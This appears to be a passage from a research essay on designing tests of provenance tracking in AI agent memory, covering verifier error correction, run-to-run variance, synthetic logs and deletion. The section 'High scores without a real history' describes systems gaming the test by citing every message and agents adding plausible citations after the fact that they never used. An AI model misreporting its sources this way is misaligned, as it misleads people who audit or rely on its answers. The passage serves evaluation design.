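These numbers assume that each claim is independent. Claims from the same history tend to share faults, so a real test would need more.

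If a and b are known, the first formula can be solved for the true share:

u = (r − b) / (a − b)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. For the worse system, it gives (0.1206 − 0.093) / 0.138 = 0.20, which is correct. But dividing by 0.138 also makes every random error about seven times larger, so the comparison still needs 8,300 claims.

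The tester also has to estimate a and b from claims with known labels. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected result. In the notation used here, their formula is

variance ≈ [r(1 − r)/n + u²·a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − u)²·b(1 − b)/m₀] / (a − b)²

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled unsupported and supported claims. Liu and Zhao had 78 and 313. Even with an unlimited number of test claims, an estimate of 20% would then have a standard error of about 12 points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to over 40%.

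When one verifier judges two systems, uncertainty about a and b mostly affects the size of the difference, not its direction, provided the verifier makes the same kinds of mistakes on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that testers must justify this assumption, and that a small remaining bias can produce a false ranking when two systems are close. In the example, the two systems would look equal if the verifier wrongly rejected 10.8% of the better system's supported claims instead of 9.3%. That could easily happen if the better system's claims were longer, since some verifiers reject more supported claims when there is more to check.

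Settings matter too. Without a tuned threshold, the same Qwen model admitted 96% to 99% of unsupported claims.

Labelling 200 claims from each system by hand is therefore likely to be more useful than running this verifier on thousands. Much of the test can avoid the problem, because the support for a claim that comes from the graph is already known, and the tester only has to recognise the claim. MemShift makes this easy because its answers are names, dates and sets, which a program can compare exactly.

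### High scores without a real history

A system that cites every message it has seen never omits a source or misses a withdrawal. One version of Xu and colleagues' reference memory similarly rechecked a value whenever anything of the same type arrived, such as any calendar entry. It missed at most 0.6% of the values that had changed, but invalidated over 99% of those that hadn't.

Long logs make it easy to spot a system that cites every entry. If three entries are relevant, citing everything has a precision of 60% with five entries but 0.6% with 500. The test should also withdraw irrelevant messages, such as the catering quote when testing the hall claim.

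An agent can also score well by adding plausible citations after the fact. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* found that roughly one in seven citations on Wikipedia-based questions named a source the model had not used. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* defines a citation as faithful if the answer causally depends on the cited document, and suggests that checking this requires information about how the citation was produced.

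Paired histories can provide some of that information. Suppose a memory cites the registration tool for the statement "95 people are coming". In a second history, the tool reports 97 and everything else stays the same. If the memory still contains 95, the citation is false. This wouldn't work for the hall claim, because 95 and 97 both fit. The tester could instead remove the colleague's guess from both histories and raise the final count in one of them to 130.

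The tester should also copy the stored sources before asking any questions, so that the system can't look for suitable ones afterwards.

### Logs that are too tidy

Messages written from a list of facts tend to be clearer than real ones. Spencer acknowledges that the invented users are tidier than real people and that the text could have been messier. This difference in clarity can change results considerably. For example, Zhang and Li's verifier removed nearly all false claims from short synthetic texts but far fewer from LoCoMo conversations.

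Testers can add vague references, half-finished plans, jokes and corrections that don't repeat the original statement. Gao and colleagues sometimes place a question's key words only in irrelevant messages, so that a simple word search finds the wrong ones. Testers can also have a second model rewrite the messages while keeping the facts fixed. When Xu and colleagues did this, the main effects kept their direction.

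A model that writes messier text can also invent facts. In the Lisbon example, it might add that the organisers had printed 95 badges, which would be evidence missing from the answer key. Spencer's checker looks for missing facts but not added ones, and a provenance test needs to check for both. It should also include a smaller set of real conversations with hand-labelled sources, to see whether systems rank in the same order on those as on the generated text.

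### Variation between runs

The same system can write different claims from the same log, so one run may miss a fault or exaggerate it. Spencer found that single runs had concealed whole types of defects. To measure the effect of a withdrawal, the tester should build several memories from each history, save them, and apply the withdrawal to one copy of each. A second copy of each should go through the same later steps without the withdrawal, to show how much would have changed regardless.

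Repeated runs do not replace additional histories. Spencer asked the 14 questions about planted claims three times each, and the graph passed all 42 trials. Because only 14 questions were different, this result suggests that the true failure rate is very probably below about 19%, rather than below the 7% that 42 independent trials would support. The nine-week histories covered only six users, so the paper's exact test could not produce a p-value below 0.031.

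The verifier's scores also vary. Liu and Zhao got slightly different scores from Qwen in two identical passes, and such differences can change the verdict on borderline claims. Testers should run the verifier more than once and report how often its verdict changes.

### Several acceptable derivations

Two systems can record different sources for the same claim and both be right. Gao and colleagues' recall formula allows for this by comparing the citations with whichever witness fits best. The formula works only if the answer key lists every witness.

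When a system cites a set of messages that isn't in the answer key, the tester should check whether the claim follows from those messages alone before marking the citation wrong. Someone who doesn't know which system cited the set can judge this by reading only those messages. If the claim does follow, the tester should add the set to the key used for every system.

How the tester questions the reader affects the result. Liu and Zhao got more stable results by asking separately whether some passages establish a statement and whether some refute it than by asking for a label such as "supported" or "contradicted". When they reworded the instructions, agreement was 0.81 to 0.91 for the separate questions and 0.69 to 0.78 for the labels.

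### Is the test unnecessary if the log is complete?

An agent with a complete log may not need stored provenance, because it can search the log for sources whenever somebody asks. There is good evidence for this. In Spencer's short histories, putting everything in the prompt gave 97.9% correct answers, at least as good as any memory system. After nine weeks, this approach scored lower than the best memory system according to one judging model and higher according to another. Gao and colleagues tested questions on which most memory systems did badly, and found that an answering model with the whole history improved from 80.0% to 93.3% when they let it reason before answering.

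Searching a longer log is harder. MemShift's histories cover a year and contain about 2.2 million tokens. After some records were deleted, a keyword search over the remaining log correctly answered 71.3% of the affected items, close to the 73.1% for the best version of the reference memory. After a definition changed, the search scored only 25.3%, compared with 91.6% for the reference memory. Most of that gap came from exact recalculation, since a memory whose model worked out the new values itself scored only 27.1%. However, that memory got only 8% of the unchanged items wrong, while the search got about a third wrong.

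The agent also has to know what to search for. If the venue corrects its capacity, the log doesn't list which stored claims the agent needs to check. The agent could recheck everything after every message, but this would take a lot of computation. In the revoked cryptographic key example, nothing in the later request would have prompted the agent to search for the key.

A new search can mislead an audit because it finds messages that could support the hall claim, whether or not the agent used them.

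The objection is weakest when a user has had a message removed from the log, because searching the log can't then reveal which stored claims still repeat it. Ding and colleagues note that a deletion must also reach summaries, caches and other copies, and that summarising may already have destroyed the links needed to find them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that legal or safety requirements can rule out full records, and that some records would do more harm than their diagnostic value justifies. It recommends measuring separately whether deletions reach every copy, because an agent can complete its task while a deleted fact still influences the answer.

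The test should include the verbatim log as a baseline. If searching the log answers the provenance questions as well as the stored history does, without taking too much time or compute, and nobody needs deletion or an audit, a developer can reasonably do without the history.
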